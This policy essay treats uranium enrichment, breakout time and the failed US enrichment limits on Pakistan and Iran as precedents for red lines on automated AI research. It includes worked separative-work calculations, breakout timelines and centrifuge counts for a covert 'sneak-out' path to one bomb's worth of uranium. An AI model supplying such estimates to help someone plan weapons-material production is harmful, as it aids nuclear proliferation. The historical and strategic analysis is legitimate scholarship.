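# Iran's uranium enrichment and nuclear latency as precedents for red lines on AI research automation

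## Uranium enrichment, breakout time and red lines

A red line is a limit that one state declares and threatens to punish another for crossing. Since 2025 some strategists have wanted states to draw one at fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop the next generation of AI without human researchers, and to threaten sabotage against any rival that reaches it. The best-known version of this proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Critics answer that AI systems take over the work gradually, so there is no single event that a government could identify as the violation. The closest precedent is uranium enrichment, where producing fuel for power stations moves a country along the same continuous scale that leads to bomb material. Since the 1980s other governments have tried several ways of defining how much enrichment is too much.

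### How centrifuges separate uranium

Uranium has several isotopes, which share the same chemistry but differ slightly in mass. Reactors and bombs rely on uranium-235 (U-235) because it can sustain a chain reaction. It makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium, and nearly all the rest is U-238. Uranium's enrichment level is the percentage that is U-235. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5 percent, while weapon designers want about 90 percent. No physical event marks the change from reactor fuel to weapons material. *What is a Gas Centrifuge?*, a technical guide for people who work on export controls, gives 20 percent as the minimum for a nuclear explosive and more than 90 percent as the ideal. Material between those levels is usable in a weapon but inconvenient.

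Uranium's isotopes are nearly identical chemically, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by mass. It usually does this with gas centrifuges, cylinders that spin at very high speed in a vacuum. Operators feed uranium hexafluoride gas into the centrifuge, and the rotation pushes the heavier molecules toward the wall. This leaves the gas nearer the middle slightly richer in U-235, and the machine draws off a richer stream and a poorer one. A single centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so engineers pipe many of them together in a cascade, where each stage passes its richer stream up to the next stage and its poorer stream back down. Enriched product leaves at the top, and the tails, which still contain some U-235, leave at the bottom. The operator decides how much U-235 to leave in the tails, since extracting more of it saves feed but takes more centrifuge work.

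The modern gas centrifuge goes back to Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who developed it in the Soviet Union after the Second World War. Wood, Glaser and Kemp recount in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* that US intelligence agents intercepted him on his release in 1956 and that he later repeated the work at the University of Virginia. Centrifuges later became the main way of enriching uranium for the world's reactors. They make it hard to draw a red line because the same machines produce both reactor fuel and bomb material. A plant can go from one to the other by passing the uranium through its existing centrifuges more times.

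### The arithmetic

Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). The unit counts neither electricity nor machines. It depends only on the amounts and enrichment levels of what goes in and what comes out. Suppose a plant takes F kilograms of feed at level f and splits it into P kilograms of product at level p and T kilograms of tails at level t. No uranium disappears, and no U-235 disappears either, so:

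F = P + T

F·f = P·p + T·t

The separative work is then:

SWU = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V is the value function, which is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as a batch gets purer in either one. Separating a batch into a richer batch and a poorer batch always raises the total value, and the SWU figure is the size of that increase.

Producing 1 kg of 90 percent uranium from natural uranium (0.711 percent by weight), with tails of 0.3 percent, requires (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) = 218.2 kg of feed, according to the two balance equations. Of that feed, 217.2 kg becomes tails. V is 1.758 at 90 percent, 5.771 at 0.3 percent and 4.869 at the natural level, so the separative work is 1.758 + (217.2 × 5.771) − (218.2 × 4.869), or about 193 SWU.

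How much of the enrichment work a plant has already done when it stops at a lower level depends on what happens to the uranium left over from the later steps. A convenient assumption is that the later steps strip their feed only to the natural level and return the remainder to the start of the plant as ordinary feed. The steps then add up to 193 SWU per kilogram of 90 percent uranium, wherever one divides them. Starting from 60 percent, the plant needs 1.506 kg of feed for each kilogram of product and has 0.506 kg of natural-level uranium left over. The remaining work is 1.758 + (0.506 × 4.869) − (1.506 × 0.081), or 4.1 SWU, so 189 of the 193 SWU, or 98 percent, went into reaching 60 percent. The same calculation gives 15.6 SWU of remaining work from 20 percent and 54 SWU from 3.5 percent.

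Enrichment removes U-238 from uranium, most of it in the early stages. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of U-238 for each atom of U-235. The ratio falls to 28 to 1 at 3.5 percent enrichment, 4 to 1 at 20 percent, and 2 to 3 at 60 percent.

Converting enrichment work into breakout time requires assuming an amount of material and a plant capacity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes, plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", the amount from which it assumes a state could make a first bomb. For highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more), this is 25 kg of U-235, which is contained in 27.8 kg of uranium at 90 percent. Many writers instead use 25 kg of the enriched uranium itself, which shortens time estimates by about a tenth. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026), an essay for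 the Carnegie Endowment, does this. The table uses 25 kg of U-235 and a plant capacity of 5,000 SWU a year, roughly that of 5,000 of Iran's first-generation centrifuges.

| Uranium on hand | Amount needed for one significant quantity | Share of the work already done | Work left | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.711%) | 6,060 kg | none | 5,360 SWU | about 390 days |
| 3.5% | 890 kg | 72% | 1,500 SWU | about 110 days |
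| 20% | 129 kg | 92% | 433 SWU | about 32 days |
| 60% | 42 kg | 98% | 114 SWU | about 8 days |

The percentage scale is thus a poor guide to how close a state is to a bomb. Enriching natural uranium to 3.5 percent, as any fuel producer does, raises the level by less than three points but cuts the remaining time by some 280 days. Going from 60 to 90 percent takes only eight days. If a government sets its limit at "weapons-grade", nearly all the enrichment work is done before the limit is crossed. The quantity of uranium matters as well as the level. A state with 42 kg of 60 percent uranium is about a week from having material for a bomb, while a laboratory with half a kilogram is still very far from one.

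These figures assume perfectly efficient cascades that run all year, with enough feed and no delay when switching between enrichment levels. They also depend on how much uranium-235 is left in the tails, the depleted uranium that enrichment leaves behind. The blog post *Coming Up Short*, which works through breakout scenarios for Iran, assumes tails of 1.5 percent when a plant enriches 3.67 percent uranium directly to 90 percent. That takes about 40 SWU and 40 kg of feed per kilogram of product. Stripping the same feed down to the level of natural uranium would take about 52 SWU and 30 kg. A state with spare feed can therefore break out faster by leaving more uranium-235 in the tails.

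### What breakout time leaves out

Breakout time is the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to do so. The last column of the table shows breakout time in its simplest form. Some real estimates are longer and others are shorter.

Reconfiguring the plant lengthens breakout time. Designers shape a cascade for a particular job, with many machines in parallel where the flow is large and few where it is small, so a cascade that suits 3.5 percent product does not suit 90 percent. Glaser (2008), in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*, simulated a typical first-generation machine to test ways around this. Under batch recycling, operators run the product through the same cascades again, which needs no new pipework but wastes some of the plant's capacity. Under cascade interconnection, they connect the cascades so that one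 group feeds the next, but they must first spend time installing the pipes.

Installing more centrifuges shortens breakout time. *Coming Up Short* estimates the effect with a crude model that starts with 5,000 SWU a year of capacity and 300 kg of 3.67 percent enriched uranium, about what the 2015 nuclear deal allowed Iran. If Iran then installed two cascades of its first-generation centrifuges a month, it would need seven months to accumulate 1,000 kg of 3.67 percent uranium and just under two more to enrich it to 90 percent. Reconfiguring the cascades would bring the total to near a year. With the same starting stock and installed capacity, the total falls to four or five months if Iran instead adds six cascades a month of centrifuges that each produce about 6 SWU a year. The paper acknowledges that these estimates are rough, and nobody outside Iran knows how many centrifuges it has in storage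 or how fast it can make more. Still, the comparison shows that limits on enrichment levels or stocks cannot remove Iran's knowledge of how to build better centrifuges faster.

Breakout time also excludes the work that remains once the material is ready. The state still has to turn the gas into metal, shape a core, build an explosive package that sets it off and, if it wants more than a test device, fit the result to a missile. In *A Redline for Iran?*, Brewer and Miller (2021) put Iran's breakout time at perhaps a month but thought it would still need a year or two to produce a weapon that a missile could carry. Governments focus on breakout time partly because they can calculate it. Fissile material is, as Levite and Dalton explain, the bottleneck that outsiders can most easily observe and count, and it is also the only part of a weapons programme that the IAEA has a mandate to monitor.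 A better reason, which Brewer and Miller point out, is that the later work is harder to find and stop because it can go on in small workshops that inspectors do not visit. Once the material has left a known plant, outsiders may have lost their best chance to intervene, even if the bomb is still a year away.

All this assumes that the state uses plants that inspectors know about. It might instead "sneak out" by making weapons-grade uranium at a secret site. Kelsey Davenport's *Constraining Iran's Nuclear Potential in the Absence of the JCPOA* (the 2015 deal), published by the Arms Control Association in 2024, describes how better centrifuges would let the state use fewer machines, take up less room and finish sooner. It also describes a mixed route, in which the state removes highly enriched uranium from its declared stock and finishes enriching it in secret. Inspectors would notice the removal,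 but someone would still have to find the secret site in time.

By the arithmetic above, the mixed route needs far fewer centrifuges. A state that wanted one significant quantity in a month, using centrifuges of 6 SWU a year each, would need about 10,700 of them if it started from natural uranium, but about 230 if it started from 42 kg of 60 percent uranium. Starting from natural uranium would require a large industrial site, while starting from the 60 percent stock would require fewer than two cascades of the size Iran uses. Levite and Dalton presume that sneaking out would take longer than an open breakout, but they doubt that anyone could rigorously estimate the difference while a sneak-out was under way.

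There is some reason to be sceptical of breakout estimates in general. Scientists inside a programme may promise their leaders too much, as Iraqi scientists did when they told Saddam Hussein they could build a weapon faster than was technically feasible. Foreign analysts mostly come from countries that built their bombs decades ago, and they may project their own caution onto a state that would settle for a cruder weapon. Calculations in separative work units (SWU) make an estimate look precise, but they are only one part of the judgement. This apparent precision matters when a threat is tied to the estimate, because governments on both sides act on the number.

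### Latency, hedging and the threshold

Specialists disagree about how to define the terms they use for states that could build nuclear weapons but have not. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), a study of Iran's conduct in the regional conflict that began in October 2023, defines nuclear latency as a country's underlying capacity to build nuclear weapons, whatever it intends. Latency ranges from low, where a country might have a uranium mine and a research reactor, to high, where it might have large enrichment plants, people who understand the relevant explosives, and suitable missiles. Hedging means deliberately keeping the option to build nuclear weapons open without building them.

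Levite and Dalton use "latency" more narrowly, for capacity that a country accumulates as a side effect of other programmes, with no plan to create a weapons option. The wider sense is more practical because analysts can describe what a country is able to do without first determining what it intends. A hedging state counts as latent only under the wider definition, so analysts who use different definitions can appear to disagree about a country even when they agree on the facts.

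"Threshold state" is the loosest of the three terms. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* acknowledges that it has no agreed definition and uses it to mean a state that could quickly turn its capability into a weapon. Levite and Dalton try to be more precise, defining a threshold state as one that has what it needs to acquire at least one nuclear explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to. On their rough scale, a merely latent state is more than two years from a device and a hedging state more than six months. States past the threshold are weeks away if they have already made the components, and hours or days away if they have cores and explosive packages in separate storage.

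Their definition of a threshold state requires much more than uranium. The state needs fissile material or a way to make it, along with work on the warhead, delivery vehicles and how its military would handle such weapons. It also needs a strategy for holding back and using the option politically. Politicians tend to use a looser definition. Levite and Dalton quote Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, as holding that a state which enriches to 60 percent is in essence a threshold state. Rubio's test is easy to apply, and it depends on the enrichment level alone rather than the whole programme. By the three-to-six-month test, a breakout time of eight days does not establish that a state is at the threshold, because other parts of the work may take longer.

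Japan is the hard case for any definition that relies on time alone. It has separated plutonium (the other bomb material) since the 1970s and, in Levite and Dalton's judgement, could probably develop nuclear weapons within months. There is little public sign that it has any active plan to. They therefore make intention part of the definition. That seems right as a description, but it causes trouble for anyone who wants to use the threshold as a tripwire. A rival can dispute what its intentions are, and can change them overnight without moving a single centrifuge. (Whether closeness to a bomb protects a state or makes it a target is a separate dispute.)

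### Where to draw the line

The standard account of why gradual advances defeat threats comes from Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped the theory of deterrence. His 1966 book *Arms and Influence* describes a child whose parents have told him to stay out of the water. He sits on the bank and puts his feet in, which doesn't yet count as being "in" the water. If nobody objects, he stands up and wades gradually deeper, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. No step was very different from what they had just tolerated. Strategists use the term salami slicing for advancing in steps that are each too small to justify the threatened response. It works because punishment also hurts the punisher, and few governments will start a war over one small advance.

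Schelling thought that some limits resist gradual erosion better than others. A limit holds best where both sides can recognize it without negotiating, such as a river, a coastline, or the distinction between using a weapon and not using it at all. Two armies can keep to a rule of "no gas" without communicating, but "only a little gas" raises the questions of how much, where and against whom. Schelling looked for salience, which depends more on what each side expects the other to notice than on how much damage lies on either side of the line.

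The enrichment scale has few obvious places to draw a red line. The clearest is zero, since any enrichment would cross it. The 20 percent mark is the conventional boundary between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium and is close to the minimum for an explosive, but the uranium's properties don't change abruptly there. Even the 90 percent mark for weapons-grade uranium is a convention based on what weapon designers prefer. Iran could have used its 60 percent uranium directly in a crude device, according to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, so a state might have bomb material without ever producing weapons-grade uranium. Zero is the only really clear limit, but it forbids the fuel production that many countries regard as their right, which gives the other side more reason to refuse it.

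The political scientist Dan Altman built a more systematic theory on Schelling's remarks. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) treats a crisis as a contest between one state that tries to take something before anyone can stop it and another that tries to deter this by declaring limits. The first state looks for gaps in the limits so that it can gain as much as possible without openly crossing a line. Altman and Nicholas Miller later applied the theory to nuclear programmes and distinguished four weaknesses: a red line can be arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable.

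An arbitrary line is vulnerable to salami slicing because the points just past it are no different in kind from the points just before it. The 2015 deal capped Iran's stock of heavy water, which is used in some reactors that produce plutonium, at 130 tonnes. Inspectors twice found Iran slightly above the cap in 2016. The 131st tonne was no different in kind from the 130th, and no party to the deal treated the excess as a reason to end it.

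An imprecise red line lets the other side dispute what crosses it. In the late 1960s Israel assured the United States that it would not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. When American officials asked in 1968 what the word meant, Yitzhak Rabin, then Israel's ambassador in Washington, maintained that an untested and unannounced weapon did not count as introduced. By 1970 leaked American intelligence, which Levite and Dalton cite, described Israel as having enough plutonium for a weapon and the parts ready for quick assembly, which did not break the assurance as Rabin interpreted it.

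A clear red line can still be incomplete if it leaves open another way to the same end. In 1977 the Soviet Union and the United States discovered that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, and both pressed it to stop. The pressure worked in that no test followed. But according to Levite and Dalton, South Africa then secretly acquired a handful of nuclear weapons, which it could do because a bomb of simple design does not need a test.

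A red line is unverifiable if the state that drew it cannot tell whether anyone has crossed it. The usual example is a red line against work on the bomb itself, as opposed to its material. US intelligence agencies announced in late 2007 that they had found Iran halted its weapons programme in 2003. If it took four years to establish publicly that this work had stopped, a threat to attack as soon as it resumed would have rested on very uncertain knowledge.

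A government that picks a line has to weigh these weaknesses against each other. A nuclear test is unmistakable, but it comes after the bomb already exists, and a state can build a bomb without one. Assembling a weapon is a real change in kind, but it can be done in a basement. Inspectors can measure enrichment levels to a fraction of a percent, but the choice of limit is arbitrary. A cap on the level alone also leaves a state free to stockpile uranium below the cap and build more centrifuges. According to the table, a state that held 890 kg at 3.5 percent would have complied with a 5 percent limit and have done 72 percent of the work for a bomb.

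The evidence for the theory comes mostly from territorial disputes, where there are many more cases. Altman collected every seizure of land by fait accompli since 1918 and found that two-thirds targeted a gray area, such as an ambiguous border or an island between two countries. That supports the claim that gaps in a limit attract challengers. The data give less support to the idea that challengers advance in small, repeated steps, like the child in the water. Altman and Miller note that they include only about seven cases in which one state took land from another in repeated slices during peacetime. Nuclear programmes may well differ, because each extra kilogram of enriched uranium comes from routine operation and needs no separate decision to provoke anyone, but this has to be shown from the cases.

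Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, argues that early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb concentrated too much on where to set the limit. He traces this to a Cold War habit in American debates, which dwelt on weapon counts and treaty loopholes and neglected the Soviet goals that determined whether the counts mattered. The example of Japan supports this criticism, since the same capacity is alarming in one country and unremarkable in another. But a threat must be tied to something the other side can see and avoid. Coercion also involves a promise to leave a state alone if it stays on its side of the line, and a state cannot easily prove that it has done so if the line depends on its intentions.

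Brewer and Miller observe that every US president since George W. Bush had put "all options" on the table to prevent an Iranian bomb. For most of those years, none of them had to think very concretely about what would trigger military action, because Iran was many months or even years from having the material. Brewer and Miller thought this was no longer true by late 2021. A government with 390 days to respond can discover a violation, argue about what it means, consult its allies and still act, but one with eight days has to have settled most of those questions beforehand, including whether the latest small step crosses its red line.

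## 1982–1990: Pakistan and the five percent limit

The United States tried a numerical enrichment limit about two decades before the dispute over Iran's centrifuges. In September 1984 President Ronald Reagan wrote to General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, Pakistan's military ruler, that enriching uranium above five percent would affect the security relationship between their countries. By June 1986 a senior US official was reporting that Pakistan had made enough highly enriched uranium for at least one bomb, but American aid continued until 1990. Many of the internal papers are now public, so readers can check what officials knew and what reasons they gave each other for not acting.

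### The limits of 1982

The Carter administration had already tried cutting aid in 1979, after discovering Pakistan's secret centrifuge plant at Kahuta, but Pakistan continued its program. The law behind the cut barred aid to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty that began enriching uranium for weapons. According to *Maintain Impediments*, a conference paper on this period, US officials had begun by mid-1979 to settle for a much later limit, under which only a nuclear test would bring a tough response.

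Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, and American support began to reach the Afghan resistance through Pakistan. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* recounts that Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, told the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping in January 1980 that the United States would set the nuclear issue aside for the time being. Under Reagan, Congress waived the 1979 sanctions and approved a large aid package, on condition that Pakistan did not test a bomb.

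Zia promised in 1981 not to manufacture nuclear weapons, transfer the technology or embarrass the United States over the issue. Both governments took this to rule out a test, but Secretary of State George Shultz (1982) told Reagan in *How Do We Make Use of the Zia Visit* that it was unclear what the promise meant short of that. By then, Pakistani purchasing agents were trying to have nuclear weapon parts made in Europe. Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Zia about this. In his cable, the State Department's *My First Meeting with President Zia*, Walters reported telling Zia that he objected to work on explosives and to unsafeguarded reprocessing (extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel without international inspection), but was not asking Pakistan to give up its nuclear energy programme. Zia denied all the allegations.

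Before Zia's visit to Washington in December 1982, Shultz gave Reagan three ways to word a warning. Reagan could say that he would end aid if the weapons work continued, that Congress would force him to end it, or only that the work would "seriously jeopardize" the relationship, without specifying the American response. Critics of the last version thought Zia would conclude that the administration was not serious and that it would rescue him if Congress moved to cut him off. Shultz thought none of the three was likely to stop the programme completely.

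Reagan raised the matter on 7 December in a private talk of about twenty minutes, according to the Reagan Library's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1982), which covers the larger meeting that followed. The library has withheld the record of the private talk, whose contents are known mainly from a "non-paper", an informal diplomatic note, that US officials gave Pakistan's foreign minister in May 1984. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program and US Security Assistance* (1986), a memorandum to the White House from the agency's director, Kenneth Adelman, quotes the non-paper. According to the note, the United States "would be obligated to terminate security assistance" if Pakistan assembled or tested a nuclear device, transferred the technology for one, violated international safeguards or began unsafeguarded reprocessing. The list did not include enrichment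 at any level, although US analysts expected Kahuta to produce the material for a Pakistani bomb.

### The letter of September 1984

Officials tried to close this gap in the summer of 1984. The CIA thought Pakistan was at least two years from producing significant quantities of bomb material, but warned that India might soon attack Pakistan's nuclear sites. Zia told the American ambassador, Deane Hinton, that Pakistan would not enrich above five percent, roughly the top of the range for reactor fuel. A later Pakistani note omitted the figure, and US officials wanted Zia to put it in writing.

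They agreed on the five percent limit but disagreed about what to threaten if Pakistan crossed it. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr 2015) describes drafts ranging from a warning that crossing the limit would have "the gravest impact", which the Pentagon preferred, to a statement that aid would end, which Adelman's agency wanted. Adelman wrote to Reagan on 4 September that making highly enriched uranium was no different in kind from the acts on the 1982 list. He feared that vaguer language would lead Zia to expect aid to continue even as he stockpiled weapons, whereas Adelman expected Congress to vote overwhelmingly to end it.

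Reagan's letter of 12 September adopted Adelman's comparison but not his threat. Reagan thanked Zia for the assurance and wrote that enrichment above five percent "would have the same implications for our security program and relationship" as the acts the two men had discussed in 1982. Burr points out that Reagan did not explicitly threaten to cut off aid. Zia could have inferred the threat by reading the letter alongside the May non-paper, which did say that those acts would lead to termination. But the draft talking points for Hinton, who was to deliver the letter, contained no penalties either. They included an assurance that the United States remained fully committed to the common effort in Afghanistan, and an offer to help deter an Indian attack if Pakistan moved towards accepting inspections.

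Zia replied on 7 November. He denied any intention of making a bomb and wrote that his enrichment plants were for research and fuel, but he did not mention five percent. He added that India had rejected his proposals for mutual inspections and that he had misgivings about the value of unilateral gestures. Staff at the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates policy in the White House, found the letter disappointing and wanted verifiable limits. (Their memo wrongly gave the limit as three percent.) Michael Armacost, the third-ranking official at the State Department, was content with Zia's earlier commitment. The administration considered delaying a missile sale to show its displeasure, but in March 1985 it notified Congress that it would supply 500 Sidewinder air-to-air missiles.

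### Past five percent

Adelman's memorandum of 16 June 1986 is the clearest internal statement that Pakistan had crossed the limit. He wrote that Zia's pledge "has been violated" and that Zia had lied again when US officials confronted him with the evidence in April. Pakistan had continued to produce highly enriched uranium since then, and Adelman thought it had overcome the last major obstacle to a weapon.

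Adelman proposed a limited response. Reagan would tell Pakistan's prime minister, Muhammad Khan Junejo, who was due in Washington in July, that he had ordered a review and was halting all action on military sales until it ended in September. Adelman wanted to make Zia choose between enrichment and aid "before conceding him both". He acknowledged that if Zia refused to give way, the administration might have to back down and lose credibility, because he assumed it would not actually want to end aid and damage its interests in Afghanistan. He still expected Zia to stop, partly because Zia valued American weapons and already had some bomb-grade material.

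Adelman's proposal to enforce the enrichment limit at the meeting seems to have won no support. The State Department's briefing book for the visit contained only tacit threats. Junejo publicly reaffirmed the five percent limit, and the White House explicitly warned him that aid would end if Pakistan acquired a weapon, a later step than exceeding the limit.

That November a *Washington Post* article, *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near*, gave the details. Its sources put enrichment at Kahuta at 93.5 percent, and one of them thought Pakistan was "two screwdriver turns" from a fully assembled bomb. The article also reported that the Soviet Union had warned Zia in June that it would not tolerate a Pakistani bomb, and that within two days the Reagan administration had told Moscow, in effect, to leave Pakistan alone. Two sources thought Pakistani leaders might have taken the American response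 as approval, but a senior official disputed this.

Armacost raised the limit with Zia in person in August 1987. According to the record of their meeting summarized in the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013), Armacost cited evidence of enrichment above 90 percent. Zia laughed off the charge and said the US government would have to accept his word. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that Armacost said in public that he had received assurances that the programme was peaceful.

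### What the president had to certify

Congress had meanwhile adopted a different condition. In the spring of 1984, senators considered a text that would have allowed Pakistan military equipment only if the president certified that it neither possessed a nuclear device nor was developing one. Senator Larry Pressler and several colleagues offered a substitute. The version that became law in 1985, the Pressler Amendment, dropped the condition on development. To continue most aid, the president had to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its acquiring one. Pressler later called this a compromise that "merely" concerned possession, in the Christian Science Monitor's *Keep the Pressure on Pakistan's Bomb Program*.

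Because the five percent limit applied to material, Pakistan could break it without making any part of a bomb. It could also produce weapons-grade uranium and still meet the possession condition, which applied to a finished object. How much closer to a bomb it could get without violating that condition depended on what counted as a device. According to Adelman's memorandum, the administration had defined possession to include having all the elements to assemble a device in a short time. On that definition, he doubted that his agency had a convincing basis for certifying Pakistan again. In its July 1986 briefing book, the State Department concluded that Kahuta, at full capacity, could make enough material for several bombs a year, but that Pakistan did not possess a device. Reagan certified Pakistan that October.

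The two conditions also differed in what happened if the president did nothing. To enforce the 1984 letter, Reagan would have had to punish a partner in wartime. Under the Pressler Amendment, aid would stop automatically unless he signed a certificate. This made the issue harder to ignore, but it also gave officials a reason not to look too closely, since an honest answer from Zia would have ended the aid programme.

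In 1987 Zia told Time, in *Pakistan Knocking at the Nuclear Door*, that his country could build a bomb. That July, customs agents arrested Arshad Pervez, a Canadian of Pakistani origin, for trying to buy a special steel used in centrifuges. A second law, the Solarz Amendment, would end aid to any government caught smuggling American goods for a bomb, unless the president waived the penalty. Adelman urged Reagan to apply the law and delay the Pressler certificate to keep up the pressure on Pakistan. Reagan certified Pakistan on 17 December, the day a jury convicted Pervez. In January 1988 he found that the Solarz Amendment applied, but waived the penalty.

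President George H. W. Bush signed the last certificate, a single sentence addressed to his secretary of state, in October 1989 (Bush 1989, *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act*). A year later he could not certify Pakistan again, and the prohibitions took effect. The United States could no longer deliver the 28 F-16 fighters Pakistan had on order, and Pakistan still had not received them when Pressler described the affair to the Senate in 1995 (Congressional Record 1995).

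### Why nobody enforced the limit

Some of the documents support reading the case as salami slicing. In his 1982 memorandum, Shultz reported that the intelligence agencies expected Zia to disguise the programme and delay its riskier and more detectable phases in order to keep American aid. In the spring of 1987, when there was already evidence of weapons-grade uranium, Richard Murphy, a senior State Department official, wrote that Zia "has approached a threshold" he could not cross without openly breaking his promise not to embarrass Reagan. Because a bomb takes many steps, officials could always point to one that Pakistan had not yet taken, which is how the Pressler certificates continued for so long.

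Small steps do not explain why the five percent limit failed. Going from five percent to more than 90 is a large increase in enrichment level. Adelman treated it as decisive, and no official in the declassified papers argues that the excess was too small to matter. Of the four weaknesses that Altman and Miller find in red lines, imprecision and unverifiability hardly apply, since the limit was a number and US intelligence detected the breach. The limit was incomplete, like any cap on the enrichment level alone, but Pakistan did not need that gap. It enriched past the limit and denied doing so.

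Many of the documents mention Afghanistan. In 1982 Shultz called Pakistan essential to American aims there. In a September 1985 assessment, which Burr summarizes, the CIA predicted that if the United States cut aid, Zia would reduce his support for the Afghan resistance and speed up his weapons work. The State Department, in its July 1987 notes for briefing Congress on the Pervez case, warned against "weakening the President's hand" in talks with the Soviets. Even Adelman, who wanted the limit enforced, assumed in 1986 that the administration would not sacrifice the war effort for it.

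The administration did not adopt milder penalties either. Adelman suggested pausing military sales. In December 1987 Norman Wulf, who was running the agency after him, proposed withholding radar aircraft until Pakistan cut its enrichment, and a reader wrote "NO" beside the paragraph. If officials had objected only that ending all aid was too drastic a response to one more step in enrichment, they could have chosen one of these options. Their failure to do so suggests that the administration was unwilling to risk the relationship at all.

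The war in Afghanistan does not fully explain why the United States retreated to a ban on tests alone. The retreat had begun by mid-1979, before the Soviet invasion, when State Department officials already thought their policy had reached a dead end and worried about Pakistan's stability. Reagan's officials also argued that aid restrained Pakistan, because a country with good conventional weapons would feel less need for a bomb. They may have believed this, but the argument also suited them because they wanted the aid to continue anyway.

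The timing of the cut-off is also ambiguous. Soviet forces finished leaving Afghanistan in February 1989, and American aid to Pakistan ended in October 1990, which fits the view that the war had protected the aid. But Bush certified Pakistan once more in between, and by 1990 Pakistan may also have moved closer to a usable weapon. *Pages 72-73 from FCO 177-8* (2023) summarizes a British diplomatic file on talks in Islamabad after the Gulf War. Pakistani officials said they had met two American conditions, on producing and processing highly enriched uranium. They refused a third, which was to destroy their existing bomb cores.

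In 1992 Pakistan's foreign secretary said publicly that production of highly enriched uranium had been frozen since 1991, according to *Pages 229-230 from FCO 177-540* (2023). If that was true, Pakistan stopped enriching for weapons within about a year of losing American aid, after ignoring warnings throughout the 1980s. This is some evidence for Adelman's guess that Zia would have stopped if the United States had forced him to choose. But by the time a president imposed the penalty, Pakistan could freeze production and still have the cores for at least one bomb, by the foreign secretary's account.

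## 2003–2013: Iran's first enrichment and the move to 20 percent

The governments that confronted Iran in 2003 wanted it to stop enriching uranium altogether, which was more than the United States had asked of Pakistan. The UN Security Council made this a legal obligation in 2006. By the end of 2012 Iran had installed more than 13,000 centrifuges, and the argument was about how much uranium enriched to 20 percent it could keep before another country bombed its plants. IAEA inspectors reported Iran's enrichment levels and uranium quantities every few months, so outsiders could compare the programme with the limits, whereas American officials had discussed Pakistan's breach mostly in secret memoranda.

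### The demand for zero

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed a secret centrifuge plant at Natanz, in central Iran. Britain, France and Germany opened talks, and in November 2003 Iran told the IAEA that it would suspend enrichment. Even with zero, the clearest point on the scale, the parties still had to settle which activities it covered. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2010), Iran extended the suspension in February 2004 to making centrifuge parts and to assembling and testing the machines. It dropped this extension in June, then agreed in November to suspend everything again. Iran called all these measures voluntary, so it could later maintain that resuming broke no obligation.

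Iran announced in January 2006 that it would resume research, and the next month it restarted enrichment tests at a pilot plant in Natanz. The Security Council passed six resolutions on the programme between 2006 and June 2010, but Iran did not comply with them. It started its main plant at Natanz in February 2007, and by the end of January 2010 it had installed 8,610 centrifuges there and was running 3,772 of them. The plant had produced about 2,065 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, and inspectors measured its enrichment at 3.47 percent. The IAEA reports these quantities as weights of gas, about two-thirds of which is uranium. By the arithmetic given earlier, this was more than enough for one bomb if Iran enriched it further. In September 2009, Iran had admitted that it was building a second plant, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges, inside a mountain at Fordow, near the city of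 Qom.

Gradualism does not easily explain why the zero limit failed. Iran crossed it openly, and the Security Council responded with sanctions, whereas Reagan had imposed no penalty on Pakistan for enriching past five percent. Iran's leaders evidently thought enrichment was worth the sanctions. They could also point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows its members to produce fissile material for peaceful purposes, so they presented the demand for zero enrichment as the denial of a right.

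The demand for suspension remained in force, but by late 2009 governments were negotiating a deal that would reduce Iran's stock of enriched uranium without requiring it to switch off its centrifuges. Iran would export most of the uranium (70 percent, according to BASIC, a British-American think tank) and later receive finished fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. Iran seemed to support the plan in October and then backed away, as PBS's *Iran Announces Plans to Increase Uranium Enrichment* (2010) reported.

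### Fuel for the Tehran reactor

The small Tehran reactor makes radioactive isotopes for medical diagnosis and treatment and runs on uranium enriched to about 20 percent. On 8 February 2010 Iran notified the IAEA that it would make this material itself. The agency asked it to wait until inspectors had adjusted their monitoring. Inspectors arrived at the pilot plant on 10 February and learned that Iran had started the evening before. It was using one cascade of 164 centrifuges, and within two days it reported reaching 19.8 percent.

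The move to 20 percent was a large jump that left Iran with less than a tenth of the enrichment work for a bomb still to do on that material. But it was hard to punish, partly because the reactor existed and did need such fuel. The IAEA's legal complaint was procedural: Iran should have given enough notice before raising its declared maximum from 5 to 20 percent. The Security Council could not easily single out the new level, because it had already forbidden all enrichment and so had set no separate limit at 5 percent. American diplomats in Vienna saw the difficulty at once, and in a leaked message, WikiLeaks' *Cable 10UNVIEVIENNA43*, they recommended separating Iran's "escalatory action" from the debate about the reactor. They preferred to take the matter to the Security Council because they expected the IAEA's board to get stuck in legal argument.

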